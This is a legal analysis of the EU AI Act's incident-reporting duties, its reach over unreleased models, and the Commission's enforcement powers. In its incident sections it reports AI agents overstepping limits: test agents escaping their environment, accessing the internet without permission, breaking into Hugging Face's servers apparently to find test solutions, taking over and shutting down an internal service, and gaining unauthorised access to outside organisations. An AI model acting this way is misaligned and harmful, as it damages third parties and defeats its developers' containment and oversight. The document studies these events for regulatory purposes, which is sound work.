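Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" causes one of several listed harms. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for signatories for each of these harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

| Result of the incident | Listed in Article 3(49) | Code's deadline for the first report |
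|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

The word "indirectly" greatly broadens the definition. If a medical app built on a model advises a patient to stop taking a vital drug, and the patient does so and dies, the app has at least indirectly led to the death, even though the patient made the decision.

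Other parts of the definition are harder to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. For example, the Act does not specify how much damage makes harm to property "serious". The best available indication is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems but interprets the same definition. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), under this draft the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage both matter, and environmental harm means irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

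The Act defines "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, and the definition fits models awkwardly. If a thief has copied a model's weights but not yet used them, no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody outside the company has suffered any of the listed harms. The Code gives the company five days to report the theft, but the company could argue that it owes no report under the Act until someone misuses the copy, when a warning would be much less useful.

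The better reading of the Code is that signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they cause none of the harms in Article 3(49) of the Act. A signatory could argue otherwise from the Code's glossary, under which the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. But that argument would leave theft of model weights, which the Code expressly includes, mostly outside the reporting duty, and it would work against the Code's aim of reducing systemic risk.

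The Code also covers near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies a model's risks, and a near miss may oblige it to reassess its framework early. A near miss alone does not require a report. The AI Office receives data on near misses mainly when they are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident, and therefore after the harm has happened.

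### From discovery to the final report

Suppose the developer from the earlier example has been selling access to its model since 1 September. Criminals then use the model to break into a payroll company and steal its customers' records.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October | The criminals steal the records |
| 8 October | The developer reads about the theft in the news, but has no sign that its model was involved |
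| 10 October | The developer finds requests in its logs that match the attack |
| 15 October | Last day for the first report |
| 12 November | Last day for an update, if the developer sent the first report on 15 October |
| 20 November | The developer has blocked the criminals, improved its filters and reassessed the risk, so the incident counts as resolved |
| 19 January | Last day for the final report |

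The theft may also infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The deadline for reporting that infringement would be 25 October, but the developer must meet the earlier deadline for the cybersecurity breach. These deadlines are presumably counted in calendar days, since the Code uses "business days" elsewhere. While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

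The five days start when the developer becomes aware of a reasonably likely link between its model and the incident. A developer can gain time by searching its logs slowly, but Measure 9.1 limits this by requiring signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents. A developer that ignored news of the theft for a month might meet the five-day deadline but still fail to comply with the Code.

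The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. Companies that have not signed it, such as Meta, have no fixed deadlines and only have to report without undue delay. A signatory that reports on the sixth day departs from the Code, but it breaches the Act only if the delay was undue.

### What a report contains

The first report covers the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that the model was involved. The provider must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. By the final report, it must add a root cause analysis, including the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The provider reports what it knows, records what is missing, and keeps the documentation for at least five years.

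The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm network act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, points out that the template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

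A recital in the Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". An incident can happen to a company that did everything the law requires, for example when criminals defeat good safeguards. If reporting were a confession, a company's lawyers would advise against it in doubtful cases. act legal compares the principle to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty.

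The recital doesn't give the developer immunity. Suppose the developer reveals in its final report that it knew for two months that its filters didn't work. Submitting the report fulfils the duty to report, but the Commission could treat the facts in it as evidence that the developer had failed to mitigate the risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first major test of the reporting duty came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) believes the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

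The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*.

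OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirm. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's reporting deadline was 25 July. The date of the report does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the deadline.

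The break-in was clearly a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but it is less certain whether it meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and there is no sign that critical infrastructure stopped working. The agents did intrude on another company's property, but copying code and data may not cause the permanent damage that the draft guidance emphasises. If the data included personal information, the incident may have infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but warns that future ones may not be. There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested.

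California's reporting law is one of the few mandatory regimes in the world. State officials said that the break-in, which OpenAI itself called "unprecedented", did not meet the law's threshold, according to GovAI.

#### The earlier warning signs

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

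These events look like near misses. Agents that could reach the internet without permission could also have attacked someone, and six weeks later they did. The Code would have had OpenAI consider such events in its own risk assessment, but OpenAI did not have to report them to the AI Office. A duty to report near misses promptly could have given the office more than six weeks' warning of the attack from the May events, or about two weeks' warning from the June alert.

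Under such a duty, companies that run many thousands of tests would report a lot of odd behaviour, and an office with a small staff could easily miss the important reports among the trivial ones. A narrower rule could cover only cases in which a model escapes an environment meant to contain it. Those cases are rarer, and the company should be investigating them anyway.

### Anthropic's model and three outside organisations

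Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing before release. A recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations over the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

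Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incident. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have confirmed that these included a formal serious incident report. It is also unclear when Anthropic first knew that its model was involved, so it is impossible to work out when a report would have been due.

Unauthorised access does not by itself meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. If the model entered three systems and did nothing there, it probably caused none of the listed harms. If it read medical records, it may have infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, it matters whether the breach was "serious", a term the glossary doesn't define. Access to three separate organisations is a good reason to think it was, but a single guest account at each would be much less serious than control of their networks.

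### The German wiki and RubyGems

In a third case, OpenAI agents turned a little-used German-language wiki into an improvised discussion forum. The activity dated from spring 2026, and OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company disclosed it publicly, according to a Reuters report cited by the consultant Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

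Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this to the Commission. Hennis wrote on 8 September that it had, and that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed it. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Euractiv is the more reliable source, since it had been questioning the Commission directly about these incidents. Hennis may have mistaken a statement about the Hugging Face report for one about the wiki.

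Even if Hennis was wrong about the filing, his legal analysis is sound. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account shows an infringement of fundamental rights obligations. Filling a dormant wiki with messages is a nuisance to its owner but hard to call serious harm to property. In an earlier article, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026), Hennis concluded that the episode fell below the Act's threshold. The episode also fits poorly into the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI probably owed no report.

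A case that came to light in September is closer to the threshold for a reportable serious incident. Independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

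If the researchers are right and the agents tried to break in but failed, this was a near miss, and OpenAI did not have to report it. If the agents succeeded, it may have been a serious breach. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly. That seems likely, but the wiki and RubyGems cases don't show that OpenAI's interpretation is wrong.

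### Whether outsiders can judge compliance

Fischer and Presta (2026) object in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently choose how, when and what to disclose after serious incidents. The reporting thresholds are vague enough to be read in several ways, and the reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether a company chose correctly.

The 2026 cases largely support this. To judge whether a company complied, an outsider needs to know how much harm the incident did, when the company learned of its model's involvement and when it filed a report. The filing date is missing for Hugging Face, and nearly all of this information is missing for Anthropic's three organisations. The confusion over the wiki also supports the point, because even a consultant who follows these rules closely apparently misidentified the incident OpenAI had reported.

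According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that suffered the break-ins and the AI developers' own announcements, rather than through the reporting rules. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, so a report's account of the cause may rest entirely on the reporting company's own work. OpenAI voluntarily brought in outside investigators after the Hugging Face break-in.

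Companies have published little about how they decide what to report. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting in September 2026, days after the researchers published their findings on RubyGems.

There is a good case for keeping the reports confidential. Under the Code, the AI Office must treat them according to the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act. A full report explains which inputs made a model do something dangerous and how it got past the safeguards, which could help someone repeat the attack. It may also describe weaknesses that the victim has not yet fixed. And a first report, written within days, will contain guesses that turn out to be wrong. If companies expected those guesses to be published,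 they would write less and report later.

These reasons apply much less to the fact that a report exists. The Commission has already told journalists that it had no formal report on RubyGems, and this does not seem to have endangered anyone. The AI Office could publish a list of reports showing the company, the type of harm, and the dates the company became aware of the incident and reported it. It could hold back an entry until the victim had secured its systems. Some companies might hesitate to file in doubtful cases if every report made headlines, but they would also risk outsiders discovering an incident missing from the list.

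The Commission could clarify the thresholds by issuing guidance on Article 55(1)(c) with worked examples that show, for instance, whether a break-in that leaves no lasting damage counts as serious harm to property. Publishing a list would not clarify them. The AI Office needs clear thresholds as much as the public does, because it may never hear of an incident that a company has classified as minor. It has since been able to question OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents only because it already knew about them.

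## Whether the duties reach models that have not been released

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report as showing that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Most duties in Chapter V of the AI Act fall on a "provider", and a company becomes a model's provider by placing the model on the EU market. Because the research model was internal-only, OpenAI may have had no duties under the Act for it.

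Companies often use models well before they sell them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's finding from early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Staff can use such models to write code or to help train the next generation, and a company may never sell some of them.

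### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the duties start when a company releases a model. Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it covers only companies that place them on the market. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so the legislators had a term that covers internal use and appear to have deliberately limited it to systems.

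The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Chapter V therefore does not apply to such a model, however capable it is. Under Article 2(8), the Act also does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they reach the market or enter service. Unlike Article 3(63), this exclusion expressly mentions testing.

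Under Recital 97, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers' duties should apply "once" their models are on the market. The recital also exempts a company that uses its own model only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

These provisions make a strong case for leaving out an experimental model that stays in the laboratory. But recital 97 supports the narrow reading less than it seems to. Its exemption for internal use has conditions, which would be unnecessary if internal use never triggered the duties. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", so the most capable models may not benefit from the exemption. One could reply that no obligation is relevant before release, but the quoted words would then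 add almost nothing.

### The broad reading

Some of the Act's duties clearly apply before release. Under Article 52, the developer in the earlier example had to notify the Commission by 15 March, before training began, although it did not plan to release the model until September. The article calls such a company a "provider" even before it has placed the model on the market. According to Lexis+, the Commission accepts in a question-and-answer paper that several duties, including notification, relate to the development stage.

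Article 52 is compatible with the narrow reading. According to Recital 112, early notice helps the AI Office anticipate a model's release, and the Act can require that notice without regulating how a company trains or tests the model.

Article 55(1)(b) more strongly suggests that the duties apply before release, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Recital 114 calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so a provider that started evaluating its model on the day of release could hardly comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* links recitals 114 and 115 to a duty to assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle.

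Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines treat that lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. According to the summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duties apply from the start of that run "once a model qualifies" as general-purpose. A company needs to know what the law requires when an incident happens, but the answer may depend on whether it later releases the model. Suppose the developer's model escapes a test in June. If the developer releases it in September, the duties applied in June, but if the developer cancels the release, they may never have applied.

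The best test is probably whether the company plans to release the model. Article 52 already depends on what a company knows about its future model, and recital 112 presents notification as preparation for a release. Under this test, a company must manage the risks of developing any model it intends to sell in the EU, but the lifecycle argument does not apply to a model it intends to keep to itself.

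#### Testing in real-world conditions

The last sentence of Article 2(8) provides that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks a company over the internet is outside the laboratory, but does not fit the rest of this definition. A planned trial in which an agent works on live websites fits it much better.

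Even when the exclusion does not apply, the Commission has to identify a duty that applies to the company. The duties in Chapter V apply to providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to show that the company was one.

#### Models inside internal systems

Pistillo suggests a way that internal use could count as placing a model on the market. Companies rarely use a bare model internally, and instead build it into a system with tools, permissions and an interface, such as a coding agent. If staff in the EU use that agent, the company has arguably put an AI system into service for its own use in the Union. Under recital 97, a model that a company integrates into its own system "should be considered to be placed on the market" once that system enters service. The company would then be the model's provider, even if it had never sold access to the model.

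Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this part of recital 97 a "hidden but significant legal fiction". A recital is a weak basis for such a fiction. In a 1989 judgment that Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. The Court would have to decide whether recital 97 merely explains what "placing on the market" means or extends the term to something the articles do not cover.

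Pistillo also argues that it would be odd to exclude internal models, because the Act would then cover a company's internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on its most powerful ones. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but it is less persuasive if Article 2(1)(a) is read as still covering the internal systems and excluding only the separate duties for the model, which is a possible reading.

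### What the Code adds

The Code of Practice is more explicit than the Act about models that have not been released. A recital in its safety chapter refers to measures throughout the model lifecycle, including development before release. Measure 4.2, the stop rule for unacceptable risks, covers a model's development and use as well as its release. The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

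The Code is voluntary, so these passages do not create a legal duty. If the Act covers development, it also binds Meta, which has not signed the Code. If the Act does not cover development, a signatory that ignores the Code during training breaks its commitment but does not break the law.

The promise still has some practical value. A signatory that tells the AI Office it has no authority over the company's testing will have trouble presenting itself as fully committed to the Code. The signatory's framework will also contain trigger points for tests during training, and the office can ask about these when the company releases the model.

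### Four cases

The two readings give different results in three of four typical cases, and arguably in the fourth.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model escapes a test | No duties | Duties if the company plans to release the model in the EU; otherwise doubtful |
| A company tests a new version of a released model | No duties for the new version until its release | Duties apply throughout |
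| A company uses a model only to write its own code | No duties | Duties if staff in the EU use the model, or if it is essential to a product sold there |
| A company never offers its model in the EU | No duties | No duties, unless harm in the EU is enough |

#### A model that escapes a test

In the Hugging Face case, the lifecycle argument covers GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had released it in the EU or planned to do so. It does not cover the research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission would need Pistillo's argument about internal systems to reach that model, and would have to show that OpenAI had put such a system into service for its own use in the Union. Running a test from the United States would not obviously count as doing so.

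OpenAI could also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company builds and uses solely for "scientific research and development". Recital 25 contrasts this with product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model enters service or reaches the market. The EU's chemicals law makes a similar distinction, and Pistillo draws on it to suggest looking at a project's purpose and scale. Training a deliberately flawed model to study how models fail would count as scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented. Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Calling a model a "research model" is not enough to qualify it for the exclusion, because the company may be doing the research to improve its products.

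An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different argument in October 2026. As quoted by Bot Mutiny, the official promised not to enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but said it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison shows why a regulator would want this power, but not that the Act provides it. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A model that breaks into a company has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service, and that the Act "very clearly" does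 not apply to development and testing. He is probably right about a model its company will never release, but given the wording of Articles 52 and 55, his statement is too broad for a model its company plans to release.

#### A new version of a released model

The Commission's position is much stronger when a company tests an update. Orrick notes that, under the guidelines, an update the original provider builds from the same pre-training run is "never a new model". If the original is already on the market, testing the update does not happen "prior to" the model's release, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not apply.

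A company could object that it has not released the new version and that the guidelines do not bind anyone. But rejecting the rule would be awkward, because the same rule lets the company keep the extra time to comply when it updates a model from before August 2025. The result is still rather arbitrary, since a company has duties throughout testing for a modest update to an old model but may have none for a far more capable model from a new pre-training run if it does not plan to release it.

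#### A model that writes the company's code

Suppose a company has engineers in Dublin and San Francisco, and all of them use an internal coding agent built on an unreleased model. The Dublin engineers use it in the EU, so Pistillo's argument applies. If only the San Francisco office used the agent, there would be no "own use in the Union", and the company would have a much stronger case that the Act does not apply.

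The company could rely on the exemption for purely internal processes in recital 97, but whether it applies depends on what the code does. If the agent maintains the software behind a chatbot that the company sells in France, it may be essential to providing that chatbot, but not if the engineers could easily do the work without it. Bird & Bird report that the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential or that affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo quotes only the words "used for internal processes" from this example, which makes the example look broader than it is.

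The definition in Article 3(63) could also help the company, because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping", and writing software is a kind of development. But the exclusion seems to cover models that a company is still developing, not finished models that it uses to develop something else. Otherwise, a company could use its most capable model on nearly all its products without having any duties for it. For a model with systemic risk, the broad reading is better here, at least when staff in the EU use the model.

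#### A model never offered in the EU

A developer that offers its model only in the United States, and prevents people in Europe from using it, does not place it on the EU market. Article 2(1)(c) extends the AI Act to companies outside the EU when the output of an AI system is used in the EU, but it does not mention general-purpose models. On this reading of the Act, the developer has no duties under Chapter V.

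The official's argument could change this. If harm to the EU market is enough, a model that its developer never offered in Europe would come under Chapter V once it broke into a European company's systems. The developer could not have known beforehand that it had to prepare a framework or a Model Report, which is a good reason to doubt that the legislators intended such a test. Without that test, the victim would have to rely on other laws, such as those on computer crime and civil liability.

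### Positions in 2026

Few people have taken a public position. Andrš warned in September that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". Pistillo, in a commentary submitted in May 2026, favours including most internal use but calls the matter an open question. Zhang Ying, in the Huxiu essay *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), called the definition's exclusion of unreleased models a structural gap and predicted that a legal concept of "quasi-providers" would emerge, with duties during training and testing. No member of the European Parliament appears to have taken a public position.

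The actions of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, suggest that she favours a broad reading, though she has not set out a legal argument. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the scientific panel on 9 October that the AI Office's first requests for information covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company can answer such questions without conceding that the Act covers its tests.

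Nobody appears to have proposed an amendment on this point. The closest proposal was Hungary's suggestion to place EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). These teams could observe unreleased models, but their presence would not make the companies providers of those models.

### What would settle the dispute

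The Commission could revise its guidelines to cover escapes and internal use. That would tell companies what to expect, but only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The question would most likely reach the EU courts if the Commission took a formal decision against a company and the company challenged it. The General Court would hear the case first, and an appeal to the Court of Justice could add years. If companies cooperate instead, which is in their interest, the courts might never rule on the question.

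The Commission's chance of winning would depend heavily on which case it chose. Its argument is weakest for OpenAI's research model, and stronger for an unreleased update or an internal system that staff in the EU use every day.

An amendment would be clearer. The EU could extend Article 2(1)(a) to companies that put models with systemic risk into service for their own use, and limit the exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) for those models. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The Commission cannot make these changes by delegated act, because its powers cover matters such as the compute threshold and the annexes, not the Act's scope. The Parliament and the Council would have to agree, and even the fast-tracked AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force.

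## The Commission's powers, procedure and fines

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, so an Irish or French regulator that suspects a model provider of a breach can't open its own investigation. The regulator can ask the Commission to act if it needs that help for its own tasks, but the Commission doesn't have to agree (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*).

Since the AI Office is part of the Commission and not an independent agency, the EU's political executive ultimately decides whether to fine a company.

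### Who does what

National authorities supervise most AI systems, as opposed to models. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) calls this division a "hybrid enforcement model".

| Body | Part in enforcement |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Monitors and investigates model providers, and supervises some AI systems |
| AI Board, representing the member states | Gives its view before the AI Office evaluates a model |
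| Scientific Panel, with 60 independent experts | Warns the AI Office about risky models and can supply evaluators |
| Advisory Forum, with members from companies, civil society and research | Gives general advice but has no role in individual cases |
| National authorities | Supervise most AI systems |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Supervises AI systems that EU institutions use |

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can warn the Commission through a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the Board, but it may also decide not to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work.

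### What the AI Omnibus added

The AI Omnibus left Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 unchanged, so the Commission still has the same powers over models as in 2024. But the Omnibus rewrote Article 75 to put more AI systems under the AI Office, including those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office now supervises both the model and the chatbot when a company runs a chatbot on its own model, while a national authority normally supervises a chatbot that an unrelated company builds on the same model.

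National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company makes both the system and the model. They include systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

The AI Office has stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises than over models. For those systems, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also fine a company that resists up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day, which is up to about €6.8 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion.

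Chapter V has no such inspections. This boundary is odd because a chatbot and its model often share staff and records. Under Article 75a(8), the AI Office may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes include Chapter V, so documents from a chatbot inspection could probably support a case about the model. The company would have a good objection, however, if the office had used the chatbot as a pretext for investigating the model.

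### How a case starts

According to DATUREX's *Recital 162*, the AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, after monitoring a provider, or when a national authority asks. It can also act on complaints and tips.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes how a downstream provider can complain under Article 89(2) about the company whose model it uses. It emails a signed form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider and gives enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The complainant can't stay anonymous, and the accused provider may later see the complaint in the case file, so a small company may well hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on.

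The whistleblower tool lets anyone with a professional connection to a model provider, such as an employee, anonymously send documents through a secure inbox and answer the office's questions. This channel may be the more valuable one for the duties in Article 55, since employees are best placed to know whether the tests in a Model Report really happened.

Members of the public have a third channel, but it covers only AI systems and excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A newspaper that thinks a developer ignored its robots.txt file therefore has no formal way to complain about the model, unless the newspaper also builds products on that model. It can still write to the AI Office, which may investigate on its own initiative.

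### Dialogue and requests for information

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office, with formal powers reserved for cases the dialogues don't resolve.

The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the office may, but need not, open before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. A structured dialogue has more legal weight than an informal one because the Commission can make binding any commitments that a provider offers during it.

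Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first. The request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

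#### Simple requests and binding decisions

In several areas of EU law, the Commission can choose between a "simple request" for information, which a company may decline to answer, and a decision that obliges it to answer. The Omnibus introduced this choice for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission has no such choice for models, and a provider must answer every request under Article 91.

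| | Simple request about a system | Decision about a system | Article 91 request about a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not answering | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for a misleading answer | 1% or €7.5 million | 1% or €7.5 million | 3% or €15 million |

In each case the higher of the two amounts normally applies, but smaller companies face the lower one for fines concerning AI systems. A company that receives questions about both its chatbot and its model should therefore check the legal basis of each question before deciding what it can leave out of its answer.

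The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation sets no minimum time for answering a request, but a provider can ask for an extension before the deadline if it gives good reasons. Providers must send documents digitally. A file that contains malware counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem. This rule could affect a developer that submits samples from its hacking tests, since some may contain working attack code.

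### Evaluating a model

Article 92 of the AI Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself in two situations, after consulting the AI Board. If the answers to its information requests are insufficient, the office can evaluate any general-purpose model to assess compliance. It can evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after a qualified alert, without first requesting information.

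Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the more detailed implementing regulation, the Commission can ask for the weights, for access to the servers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, and more if the evaluation needs it. Its decision must specify the access and the deadline, and can set a minimum speed so that a provider can't frustrate the tests with a slow connection.

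The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could learn their questions and train the model to answer them well.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it checks an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the provider "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. That flexibility is useful because few organisations can test the most capable models, and developers already pay several of them. A strict rule might leave only evaluators who had never tested a frontier model.

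The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. A provider will therefore rarely be able to stop an evaluation this way.

### Requiring changes or withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out three kinds of measure that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate":

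| Measure | Specific condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

These are requests in name only, since the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The first row leaves out Article 55. The Commission can tell a provider with no copyright policy to adopt one, but it can't use the same provision to order an assessment from a provider that has never assessed its model's systemic risks. It would have to either evaluate the model and find a serious concern before requiring mitigation, or restrict the model. Oddly, the most drastic measure has a looser condition than the milder one. In practice, the principle of proportionality prevents much of this problem, because the Commission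 would have trouble justifying a ban when a smaller step would do. The Commission can also fine the provider for breaching Article 55 without any evaluation, and the prospect of a fine may be enough to make the provider carry out the assessment.

Only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can avoid such an order by making binding commitments under Article 93(3) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu). Once the Commission has accepted the commitments, it can declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. The provider avoids a long case, and the Commission gets a specific promise to enforce instead of the general wording of Article 55. If the provider breaks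 the promise, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

#### Emergency measures

Because the full procedure could take too long in an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on initial examination.

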